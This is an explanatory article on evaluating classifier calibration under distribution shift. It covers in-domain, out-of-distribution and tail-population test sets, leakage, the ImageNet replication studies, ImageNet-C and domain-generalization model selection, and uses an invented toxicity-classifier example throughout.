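# Testing classifiers under distribution shift: in-domain, out-of-distribution and tail-population test sets, and how calibration is measured

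## Calibration, distribution shift and the three test populations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for emails, tumour or no tumour for tissue slides, and toxic or not toxic for reader comments. Many classifiers also assign a probability to each class, and people act on those probabilities. For example, a moderation team might let software delete every comment with a toxicity probability above 95% and send the doubtful ones to a human. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. If a quarter of the comments above 95% turn out to be harmless, the software is deleting comments it should have sent to a human.

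Developers usually test a classifier on data that resemble its training data. Its predicted probabilities may match observed frequencies on those data but not on comments from another website, or about a group of people the training data rarely mention. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it later classifies. Testing for its effects requires three kinds of test set: one from the same source as the training data (in-domain), one from new sources (out-of-distribution, or OOD), and one from groups that are rare in the original source (tail populations).

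### From scores to confidence

A neural-network classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any real number and have no fixed sum. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a classifier gives a comment a logit of 2.1 for "toxic" and 0.3 for "not toxic" (invented numbers). The exponentials are 8.17 and 1.35, their sum is 9.52, and the probabilities are 86% and 14%. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, here "toxic", and its confidence is the probability of that class, here 86%. Confidence is different from the probability of toxicity. If a comment has a 3% probability of being toxic, the classifier predicts "not toxic" with 97% confidence. With two classes, confidence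 is never below 50%.

Doubling both logits raises the confidence from 86% to 97% without changing the predicted class. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, depends only on the predicted class, so two classifiers can have the same accuracy and very different confidence.

### What calibration means

Weather forecasters worried about calibration long before machine learning existed. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an explanation that the UK Met Office used to give of an 80% chance of rain. A dry day after such a forecast does not make the forecast wrong, because the forecaster never claimed that rain was certain. The forecaster's probabilities can only be judged over many days, and rain should fall on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast.

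Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For a classifier, the event "the predicted class is right" takes the place of rain: of predictions made at 80%, 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the condition that a perfectly calibrated classifier meets at every confidence level c between 0 and 1:

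P(correct | confidence = c) = c

The left side is the probability of a correct prediction among all inputs that receive confidence c. We can't compute it exactly from a finite test set, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two inputs share the same value. We therefore have to group predictions with similar confidence. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over these groups.

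A coarser check subtracts accuracy from mean confidence over the whole test set. When the difference is positive, it is called overconfidence. A large difference means the classifier is miscalibrated, but a classifier can also be miscalibrated when the difference is zero, because predictions at 95% confidence that are right less than 95% of the time can offset predictions at 60% confidence that are right more than 60% of the time.

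Silva Filho and colleagues point out that the condition above, which they call confidence calibration, is the weakest of three definitions in use. It concerns only the top class. The strictest definition concerns the whole list of probabilities: inputs with a forecast of 70%, 10% and 20% for three classes should fall into those classes in those proportions. The survey treats the definitions as equivalent when there are only two classes, but a two-class classifier can satisfy confidence calibration and still give miscalibrated probabilities for each class. Suppose a classifier predicts "toxic" at 80% for 100 comments and is right on 70, and predicts "not toxic" at 80% for another 100 and is right on 90. It is right on 160 of 200, or 80%, so it satisfies confidence calibration, but a moderator who reads "80% toxic" as an 80% chance will overestimate that chance by ten points.

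Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a classifier is useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier which predicts the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about any particular input. On a site where 10% of comments are toxic, such a classifier would label every comment "not toxic" with 90% confidence and be right 90% of the time. If the same classifier were then used on a site where 30% of comments are toxic, its confidence would still be 90% but its accuracy would be 70%, making it overconfident by 20 percentage points.

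Calibration is a property of a classifier and a distribution together, because the P in the formula is a probability over some population of inputs and labels. A claim that a classifier "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete without a named population.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for an input and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each input occurs together with each label, and it splits into two factors in two equivalent ways:

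p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The first product corresponds to drawing a comment and then asking how likely it is to be toxic. The second corresponds to first choosing whether the comment will be toxic and then drawing one from the toxic or the harmless comments. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions in training and testing. The named kinds of shift are distinguished by which factor changes.

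Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. For example, when a news site opens a sports section, its comments fill up with match slang, but moderators would judge any given comment as before. If a classifier's probabilities equalled p(y | x) for every possible comment, it would stay calibrated through any covariate shift. Real classifiers are at best calibrated on average. Among predictions made with 90% confidence, those on political arguments may be right 97% of the time and those on jokes 80% of the time, averaging 90% in the training mix. If jokes make up a larger share of these predictions on another site, fewer than 90% will be right, and the classifier will be overconfident.

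Label shift changes p(y) and keeps p(x | y) fixed. For example, a troll campaign might raise the share of toxic comments from 10% to 30% without changing what toxic or harmless comments look like. This kind of shift caused the problem with the constant classifier above, and it would affect an ideal classifier too, because p(y | x) depends on p(y) through Bayes' rule. The campaign changes the odds that a random comment is toxic from 1:9 to 3:7, which multiplies them by about 3.9. For a comment that used to have a 50% chance of being toxic, the odds rise by the same factor, from 1:1 to 3.9:1, so its true probability of being toxic is now 79%. A classifier that learned from the old mix still outputs 50%.

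In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. For example, a site might change its rules so that swearing at nobody in particular no longer counts as toxic. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives an extreme example in which every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat", while the pictures stay the same. This change can't be detected from the pictures without new labels, which is one reason to pay for labels on new data instead of only monitoring the inputs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "concept shift" for cases in which the other factor, such as p(x), stays fixed. The wider definition, which lets p(x) change as well, suits moderation better, since a new website with its own rules will also have its own comments.

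Which assumption is natural depends partly on the direction of causation. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends assuming covariate shift when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Comment moderation fits neither neatly, because the text determines the moderator's verdict but the writer's hostility came first and shaped the text. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) attributes the popularity of the two assumptions to their intuitive appeal and ease of computation, and reports the criticism that neither suffices alone for common tasks. It works instead with a type of shift that comprises both. It seems safest to treat the three named shifts as problems that can occur together when a classifier moves from one website to another.

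### Domains and their weights

The factors say what changes. Someone who has to assemble a test set needs to know where to get the data, and for that a second description is handier. It comes from WILDS, a benchmark of datasets with shifts from real applications. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, treat all data as a mixture of domains. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one website; it can also be a group, such as the comments that mention a particular religion. Let P_d be the distribution of inputs and labels in domain d, and let q_train(d) and q_test(d) be the shares of that domain in training and testing. Then:

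P_train = Σ_d q_train(d) · P_d

P_test = Σ_d q_test(d) · P_d

The distributions P_d are the same in training and testing, and only their weights differ. We can therefore define each kind of test set by comparing the training weights with the test weights.

If the lists are equal, the two mixtures are the same distribution and the test set is in-domain.

If every domain with a positive weight in testing has zero weight in training, the training and test domains are disjoint and the test set is out-of-distribution. Koh and colleagues call this setting domain generalization. In one of their datasets, the training slides come from some hospitals and the test slides come from a different one. They add that the training and test domains are typically similar, which keeps the problem tractable, although the formula doesn't require this similarity.

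The tail case lies between the in-domain and out-of-distribution cases. Every test domain also occurs in the training data, but in a different proportion, which Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift. A tail test set is the extreme version, where all the examples come from a domain that made up perhaps 3% of the training data. Developers tend to care about average error when testing on new hospitals, but when testing across groups of people they tend to care most about the group with the worst results, so they report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups tested.

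Some settings combine OOD and tail testing. WILDS includes satellite images in which the test years are new but the regions also appear in training, and the classifier should do well in each region. The difference between tail and OOD is one of degree. As q_train(d) shrinks towards zero, a rare domain becomes an absent one, and a domain with five training examples in a million is already almost unseen.

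Changing the weights of the domains in a mixture can produce covariate shift, label shift or concept shift, depending on how the domains differ. If all domains share the same p(y | x), new weights can produce only covariate shift. If the domains differ only in their class frequencies, the result is label shift. If the moderators of two sites judge the same words differently, changing the proportions of the two sites changes p(y | x) for the mixture, which is concept shift.

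### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

In all of the cases so far, the test inputs belong to one of the known classes. Many researchers instead use "out-of-distribution" for inputs that belong to none of them. Ovadia and colleagues test classifiers on shifted inputs whose true label is still one of the k classes, and separately on inputs from a completely different dataset that fit none of those classes. No prediction can be right on the second kind, so one can't compare confidence with accuracy and can only check whether the classifier becomes less certain.

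A plain toxicity classifier rarely receives an input that belongs to none of its classes, because nearly any comment is either "toxic" or "not toxic". A classifier that sorts abuse into insults, threats and obscenity can receive one, such as a comment giving a stranger's home address. Softmax still distributes 100% of the probability over the three known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on known classes cannot be expected to recognise inputs from outside them. Their example is a cat-dog classifier that confidently misclassifies an airplane.

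The desired behaviour depends on the type of shift. According to Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, researchers use covariate shift mostly to test whether a classifier generalises, whereas the classifier should make no prediction on inputs from new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, with a bicycle as the unknown category and night-time as the changed condition, so an image of a bicycle at night would have both.

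Papers use these terms inconsistently. Yang and colleagues call the arrival of new classes "semantic (label) shift", although label shift as defined above involves no new classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for a changed relation between input and label, which is concept shift. Farquhar and Gal complain in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* that the ambiguity lets people believe they have made general progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four types of OOD data. For calibration, the most important distinction is whether the inputs have valid labels. From here on, "OOD" without qualification means data with valid labels.

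### A toxicity classifier on three test sets

In an invented example, a classifier trained on data from a single website labels comments as toxic or not toxic. Its developers test it on 10,000 new comments from that site and 4,000 from another. They then look separately at the 300 of the 10,000 that mention a small religious group.

| Test set | Comments | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
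|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own site (in-domain) | 10,000 | 92% | 93% | 1 point |
| Another site (OOD) | 4,000 | 84% | 91% | 7 points |
| Own site, mentions the group (tail) | 300 | 78% | 92% | 14 points |

Confidence falls by at most two points, from 93% to 91%, while accuracy falls by as much as 14 points. A moderator with only the confidences and no labels would see almost no sign that anything was wrong in the second and third rows.

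The mixture formula explains how the first row can show such a small gap when its test set includes the comments in the third row. Accuracy and mean confidence are both averages over inputs, so on any mixture each is the weighted average of its values in the separate domains, and so is the difference between them. The 300 comments in the third row are 3% of the in-domain set, so their 14-point gap adds only 0.42 points to the site-wide figure. The classifier is right on 8,966 of the other 9,700 comments, or 92.4%, at a mean confidence of 93.0%, a gap of 0.6 points.

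If a news event made half of all comments on the site mention the group, and both kinds of comment otherwise stayed the same, overconfidence would rise to 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 7.3 points. That is close to the 7 points the developers found on the other site. Their result could mean that the other site's users write in ways the classifier never learned, or that the site simply has more of the comments the classifier already handled badly on the original site. To tell which, the developers would have to record the group or topic each test comment concerns and compare comments about the same group or topic across the sites.

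## Building the in-domain test set

The toxicity classifier is 92% accurate on its own site and 84% accurate on the new one. If the 92% is an overestimate, the drop looks larger than it is, and the developers will blame the new site for errors that the classifier also makes on its own. They should therefore build the in-domain test set first, and most of the work is keeping it separate from the training data.

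### Choosing the unit

Labelled data often come in clusters of similar items. One patient provides several tissue slides, one author writes hundreds of comments, and one wildlife camera takes thousands of photographs of the same clearing. If a random split sends some of an author's comments to training and the rest to testing, the classifier can learn the insults that author uses most and raise its test score by recognising them. Developers therefore choose a unit, such as the author, before splitting the data, and keep everything from one unit in the same split.

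Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, count this overlap as a form of leakage, which they define as a spurious relationship between inputs and labels that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They cite a histopathology study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested on further observations of patients from the training data. They also keep a running list of such errors at Princeton University under the same title. One review on the list found this kind of overlap in all 17 satellite-imaging papers it covered.

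The right unit to hold out depends on what will be new when the classifier is in use. Kapoor and Narayanan accept overlap between training and test data if the claim concerns data with the same overlap, so testing on regulars is fair on a site where they write nearly all the comments. But if the classifier will also be tested on a second site, there is another reason to hold out whole authors, because nearly every author there will be new to it. If the in-domain test set contained familiar authors, the drop from 92% to 84% would mix the effects of unfamiliar authors and an unfamiliar site. Similarly, slides from a new hospital come from new patients, so the in-domain test slides should come from new patients at the old hospitals.

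Comments under the same article also share names and topics, but holding out both authors and articles leaves few comments for testing. If the developers reserve 5% of each at random, and test only on comments where both the author and the article are reserved, the test set contains about 0.25% of all comments. It's usually more practical to hold out only authors or only articles.

The unit used to split the data also has to be smaller than the domain. Koh and colleagues treat each of the 323 cameras in their wildlife dataset as a domain, so splitting by camera produces an out-of-distribution test set. An in-domain test set would need unseen photographs from the training cameras, so the unit might be a day, or a burst of photographs taken a few seconds apart.

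### Removing near-duplicates

When forty accounts post the same paragraph, splitting by author can still put copies in both the training and test sets. The developers therefore look for near-duplicates before they split, for example by lowercasing the text, removing punctuation and comparing overlapping runs of words. They can delete all but one copy, but if copied spam makes up 5% of the site's comments, the test set will no longer match the distribution moderators see. Alternatively, they can keep the copies and treat all the authors who posted them as a single unit when splitting.

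Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how duplicates affect test scores by running a clean and a leaky procedure on each of up to 2,047 two-class tabular datasets and comparing the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a toxic comment, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Copies of test rows in the training data raised the AUC most for methods that can memorise single examples. When 5% of rows had duplicates, the AUC rose by 0.011 more for unconstrained decision trees than for logistic regression, a simple linear method, and when 30% did, by 0.064 more. Large neural networks can also memorise examples, but Roth did not test text or images.

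Developers who copy examples of a rare class to give it more weight in training should do so after the split, and only in the training set. Roth found that copying before the split added 0.247 to the AUC on samples of 50 rows and 0.069 on samples of 2,000.

### Splitting into four parts

Suppose the site has 200,000 labelled comments (an invented figure). The developers assign each author at random to one of four parts:

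- Training, 85%: the classifier learns from these comments.
- Model selection, 5%: the developers compare versions of the classifier and decide when to stop training.
- Calibration, 5%: they adjust the probabilities of the version they chose.
- Test, 5%, or about 10,000 comments: they measure accuracy and calibration at the end.

They also save the list of which author went where, so that they can test later versions on the same split.

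If the developers compared versions on the test set instead, the winner's score would be too high, because it would have won partly by luck. Roth found that picking the best of ten configurations by test score gave an AUC 0.040 higher on average than an honest evaluation of a random configuration. Some of that difference is real, since the best of ten is usually better than a random one. Random seeds isolate luck better, because versions that differ only in their seed should be about equally good. Picking the best of ten seeds added 0.059 on samples of 2,000 rows but only 0.005 on samples of 10,000. Luck therefore matters less for the 10,000 comments as a whole than for the 300 that mention the religious group.

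### Why calibration needs its own data

Any method that adjusts a classifier's probabilities learns from labels, and it can fit chance patterns in a small sample. One simple method groups predictions with similar confidence and replaces their confidence with the group's observed accuracy. Suppose 50 test comments have confidence around 75%, the classifier gets 33 of them right, and its long-run accuracy on such comments is 72% (invented numbers). The method changes the confidence to 66%, which is further from 72% than the original 75%. If the developers then measure calibration on the same 50 comments, the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. It would be zero for any number of correct predictions, so the developers can't use this measurement to detect a bad adjustment.

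On new comments, the classifier will be right 72% of the time at 66% confidence. The adjustment has reduced the measured error from 9 points to zero but doubled the true error from 3 points to 6. A 6-point sampling error in the observed accuracy is not unusual with 50 comments, because the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 50), or 6.3 points.

Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, is much less able to overfit chance patterns in the data. But if that number is fitted on the test data, the test can't show whether it works on other data. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained image classifiers on some subtypes of broad categories and tested them on other subtypes of the same categories. For one network on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, ECE on the new subtypes was 21.7 points. A temperature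 fitted on held-out images of the familiar subtypes lowered it only to 17.8. When the researchers fitted the temperature on the new subtypes instead, most of the difference in ECE between new and familiar subtypes disappeared. Developers who tune and test on the same data would therefore report better calibration than their users would get.

Su and colleagues did not fit their main calibrators on the test images, but they used the same split to select the model and fit the calibrator, which saves labels. The selected model may look slightly too accurate on those images, and the calibrator would then correct too little of its overconfidence. With one fitted parameter and thousands of images, the effect is probably small, but a separate calibration split avoids it.

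Roth found that fitting a calibrator on all the data, including the test rows, changed the AUC by only 0.001. This is weak evidence that the practice is safe, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which common two-class calibrators largely preserve. The AUC would hardly change even if the practice made the calibration measurement worthless.

### How leakage shows itself

Leakage usually inflates the test score. Kapoor and Narayanan documented this in political science, where several papers had reported that complex methods such as random forests predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression. They found 12 papers on the topic that used a train-test split and shared their complete code and data. Four had errors, and those were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex methods. After correction, the lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in one paper, and in the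 other three the complex methods did no better than logistic regression.

One of the four teams had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and one had included proxies for civil war as inputs. A reader could not have found any of these errors from the text of the papers, so Kapoor and Narayanan had to examine the code and rerun the analyses.

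*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) reports 294 papers affected by leakage, down from 329 papers in 17 fields in its preprint. The paper's running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These counts include only errors that somebody looked for and found, so they don't give the rate of leakage in machine-learning research as a whole.

Some leakage does less damage than this. Roth found that computing the averages used to rescale inputs on the full dataset, which textbooks commonly warn against, made almost no difference to the AUC. Replacing each category with the average label of its members, including those in the test set, raised the AUC by 0.021. It therefore makes sense to look first for steps that use the test labels.

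The developers of the toxicity classifier can also repeat the evaluation with a random split. If accuracy is much higher than with the split by author, the classifier is benefiting from familiar authors. The developers can then take the test comments that the classifier got right with the highest confidence and search the training data for near-copies that the first search missed.

### The new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

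A clean split still tests a classifier only on data from one collection effort. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues first repeated the collection for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they repeated the collection for two image benchmarks.

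For the 2019 CIFAR-10 test set, researchers drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original creators had used, and matched the mix of keywords in each class to the original. Two of the researchers labelled the images, whereas paid students had labelled the original set. For ImageNet, the researchers went back to the photo-sharing site Flickr and considered only photographs from a similar period to the originals. At least ten crowd workers looked at each grid of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given class. The share of workers who select a photograph is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original ImageNet photographs, so the researchers could estimate the selection frequencies in the old test set and choose 10,000 new photographs to match them.

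Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best classifier went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point either way, which is too small to explain these drops. The rankings hardly changed. The classifier ranked first on the old ImageNet test set came third on the new one, and the one ranked fourth came first.

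Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If the drop in accuracy on new images came from years of tuning classifiers on the old test sets, the newest classifiers should have gained little on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They concede that reuse might have inflated all the old scores by a similar amount, which this comparison wouldn't detect. Roth cites the ImageNet drop as evidence of inflation from reuse, but the gains on the new images give little support for that reading.

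Accuracy depended heavily on which photographs were chosen. When Recht and colleagues sampled from all candidates with a selection frequency of at least 70%, average accuracy was only 3.2 points below the original. With the ten most frequently selected photographs in each class, it was 2.1 points above the original. All three versions had correct labels and drew on the same pool of photographs.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to the matching step. A vote by ten workers is a noisy measure of how recognisable a photograph is. ImageNet's photographs had already passed one selection, whereas the new candidates included many that were hard to recognise. If eight of ten workers select a new candidate, that vote is therefore more likely to be too high than the same vote for an ImageNet photograph. As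 a result, matching on votes lets in new photographs that are harder than the ImageNet photographs they are supposed to match.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates, with density p_Flickr, and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet, with density p_ImageNet. If n workers vote on each photograph, the distribution in the matched set is:

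p_matched = n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the unfiltered candidates have a weight of 4/14, or 29%. With 40 workers, the weight would be 9%. The bias shrinks as the number of votes grows but never reaches zero.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. They estimate that correcting for the bias reduces the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The rest could come from other differences between the photographs or from reuse of the old test set, and they can't separate the two with their data. Their analysis doesn't cover the drop on CIFAR-10.

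### Checking that the distribution is the same

Recht and colleagues had detailed documentation of the original procedure, but their data still had a different distribution. A moderation team that labels new comments a year later, with different annotators, has less reason to expect the distributions to match. Labeling one pool of comments and then splitting it at random by unit is safer, because all four parts then share the same period, instructions and annotators.

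If the test comments have to come from a later batch, the team can use a technique from the ImageNet study and mix several hundred old comments into the new batch without telling the annotators which are which. If the first annotators labelled 10% of the old comments toxic and the current annotators label 14% of them toxic (invented numbers), the labelling standard has changed. To compare the inputs, the team can train a second classifier to tell training comments from test comments. If it does clearly better than guessing on comments it hasn't seen, the two sets differ. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the inputs are similar, and it doesn't show whether the labels are consistent.

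Comments from later months work better as a separate test set. Roth found that, on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, random splitting gave an AUC about 0.023 higher on average than splitting by time.

An error in the in-domain score affects every later comparison. Suppose the developers had skipped the search for duplicates, and 3,000 of the 10,000 test comments had copies in the training data. If the classifier got all of these right at 99% confidence and performed as before on the rest, its in-domain accuracy would be 94.4% and its mean confidence 94.8%. The drop in accuracy on the other site would appear to be 10.4 points instead of 8, and the increase in overconfidence 6.6 points instead of 6, even though the results on the other site had not changed.

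## Building out-of-distribution test sets

An out-of-distribution test set, unlike an in-domain one, has to represent sources the developers don't have yet, so they must guess what will change. In the toxicity example, they used 4,000 comments from another site. Comments from their own site two years later, or from a site in another country, would probably have given different figures, so the classifier has no single out-of-distribution accuracy.

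Developers first need to decide what kind of shift to test, then which whole domains to keep out of training, and finally whether to reserve one of those domains for choosing between models.

### The kind of change

An out-of-distribution test set should contain the change that the classifier will meet in use. Developers who plan to sell a tumour detector to new hospitals should hold out some hospitals from training, and developers classifying next year's satellite images should hold out the latest years. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to identify such changes for WILDS, whose held-out domains include cameras, countries, laboratory batches, product reviewers and code repositories.

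Natural domains often differ in several ways at once. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) list the shifts in eight image tasks, four of which combine two or more. Moving between their chest X-ray collections changes the scanners, the patients and the share of patients with disease. A new hospital would change all of these too, so the test is realistic, but it can't show whether the scanner caused a loss of calibration. Their mammography data, where they list only a change of scanner, are better for measuring the scanner's effect.

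Testing each change separately can miss problems that appear only when changes are combined. In FMoW, the WILDS dataset for classifying land use from satellite images, the training images date from before 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2015 and the test images from 2016 or later. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy differed between world regions only on the later images. Developers who compared regions within the training years and measured only average accuracy on later years would have missed these differences.

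### Which domains to hold out

The number of held-out domains often matters more than the number of examples. With 4,000 comments, the 84% accuracy has a random sampling error of only about 1.1 points either way, but that margin applies only to the one site tested. Suppose accuracy varies between new sites with a standard deviation of 6 points (an invented figure). Accuracy on one randomly chosen site then estimates the average across new sites with a standard error of about 6 points, however many comments the developers label there. Labelling 400 comments from each of ten sites takes the same effort and reduces the standard error to about 2 points.

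Choosing test domains at random gives an estimate of performance on a typical new domain. Koh and colleagues did this for iWildCam, their wildlife dataset, with 243 cameras for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing. Choosing the most unusual domain gives a harder test, which will probably underestimate performance on a typical one.

Domains also differ in size and in their mix of classes. The iWildCam cameras supplied between 1 and 8,494 photographs each, so accuracy over all photographs mostly reflects performance on the busiest cameras. About 35% of the photographs contain no animal, but the share varies by camera. The baseline classifier was right on 62.7% of photographs from the validation cameras and 71.6% from the test cameras, partly because the validation cameras had fewer empty photographs. On macro F1, which weights rare species as much as common ones, it scored higher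 on the validation cameras (37.4) than on the test cameras (31.0). It's worth recording the class frequencies in every domain before comparing accuracies.

### Camelyon17: training at three hospitals and testing at a fifth

The WILDS version of Camelyon17 contains 50 slides of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, and the classifier has to decide whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. The hospitals' slides differ mainly in how laboratories stained the tissue. The researchers split the patches as follows:

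- Training: 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals.
- In-domain validation: 33,560 other patches from the same 30 slides.
- OOD validation: 34,904 patches from the ten slides at a fourth hospital.
- OOD test: 85,054 patches from the ten slides at the fifth hospital, whose patches looked the most distinctive.

They trained the same network ten times with different random seeds, and used the fourth hospital to choose the settings and the stopping point. Mean accuracy was 93.2% on the in-domain patches, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across seeds, so a team that trained only once could easily have reported 64% or 77%.

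Results at the two new hospitals differed by almost 15 points, partly because the model was chosen using data from the fourth hospital, which raises its score there. Even so, Koh and colleagues warn that testing at a single new hospital may not be enough.

The in-domain patches come from the training slides, so some of the 23-point drop may be due to new patients rather than the new hospital.

Koh and colleagues also balanced the classes, so half the patches in each split contain tumour. This makes accuracy easy to interpret, but tumour patches are usually much rarer on whole slides. Because of this label shift, a classifier calibrated on the balanced patches would overestimate the probability of tumour on whole slides.

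### ImageNet-C: 15 corruptions at five severities

Developers who can't get data from a second source can alter the inputs they have. For images, the best-known test set of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
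- Weather and light: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital changes: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of each photograph. Researchers normally train on clean photographs, test on all 75 versions, and plot accuracy or calibration error against severity.

A corrupted test set reuses the labels of the clean photographs, so it needs no new annotation. The subjects and class frequencies also stay the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the corruption. A test set from a held-out hospital has neither advantage. However, a heavy blur can remove the detail that distinguishes two breeds of dog, so that no classifier could recover the label. Some loss of accuracy at high severity is therefore unavoidable, but a classifier could still avoid overconfidence by lowering its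 confidence on blurred images.

The developers of the toxicity classifier could do something similar by misspelling 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the words in their 10,000 in-domain comments. They could then measure how quickly the classifier's confidence falls as spelling gets worse, but not how it handles another site's slang, which the altered comments don't contain.

Robustness to such synthetic shifts does not necessarily carry over to natural ones. Koh and colleagues cite studies in which classifiers were robust to image corruptions but not to shifts between datasets, and a training method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. However, they also cite a case in which training with artificial blur improved accuracy on naturally blurred photographs. Synthetic tests are probably most useful when they imitate a specific fault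 that developers expect, such as a dirty lens.

Roschewitz and colleagues note that most studies of calibration under shift have relied only on corrupted versions of CIFAR and ImageNet. When they tested on natural shifts, recent methods designed to preserve calibration under shift did not necessarily do much better than simpler ones.

### Holding out each domain in turn

When only a few domains are available, the test result depends heavily on which one the developers hold out. In leave-one-domain-out testing, they hold out each domain in turn. With data from four websites, for example, they train four classifiers, each on three of the sites, and test each classifier on the site it hasn't seen.

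DomainBed, a software package introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), compares training methods on seven image datasets by testing them on domains held out of training. One of these datasets, PACS, has four domains. When each was held out in turn, ordinary training reached 97.8% accuracy on photographs, 88.1% on art paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons. The average is 85.7%, but the results differ by almost 20 points, so it's better to report all four.

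Developers would normally train the classifier they deploy on all the data, rather than use one of these four. The results therefore estimate how well the training procedure works on a new domain. They are not independent, because any two of the four training sets share two domains.

### Choosing a model without the test domain

Versions of a classifier that perform alike on familiar data can differ on new data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing a version:

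- Pooled validation: set aside part of every training domain, combine these parts, and choose the version with the highest accuracy on them.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation: hold out each *training* domain in turn, choose the settings with the best average accuracy, and retrain on all the training domains. The test domain plays no part in this.
- Test-domain validation: choose the version with the highest accuracy on a separate sample from the test domain.

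*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports results for models selected using labeled data from the test domain, but does not consider this a valid way to benchmark because that domain is supposed to be unseen. It limits the selection to 20 hyperparameter settings per training method and does not allow early stopping.

The table compares ordinary training, which minimises average error, with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every domain. Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in which colour helps predict the label, but the relation between the two changes from domain to domain. All figures are accuracies on held-out domains.

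| How the version was chosen | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | Seven datasets, ordinary | Seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test-domain validation | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ordinary training by 11.7 points when both are selected with test-domain validation, but is 0.2 points behind when both are selected with pooled validation. A paper that used test-domain validation for IRM and pooled validation for ordinary training would report an 18-point advantage, most of it due to the test labels. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the same selection procedure for every method, none of the eight specialised training methods in DomainBed beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

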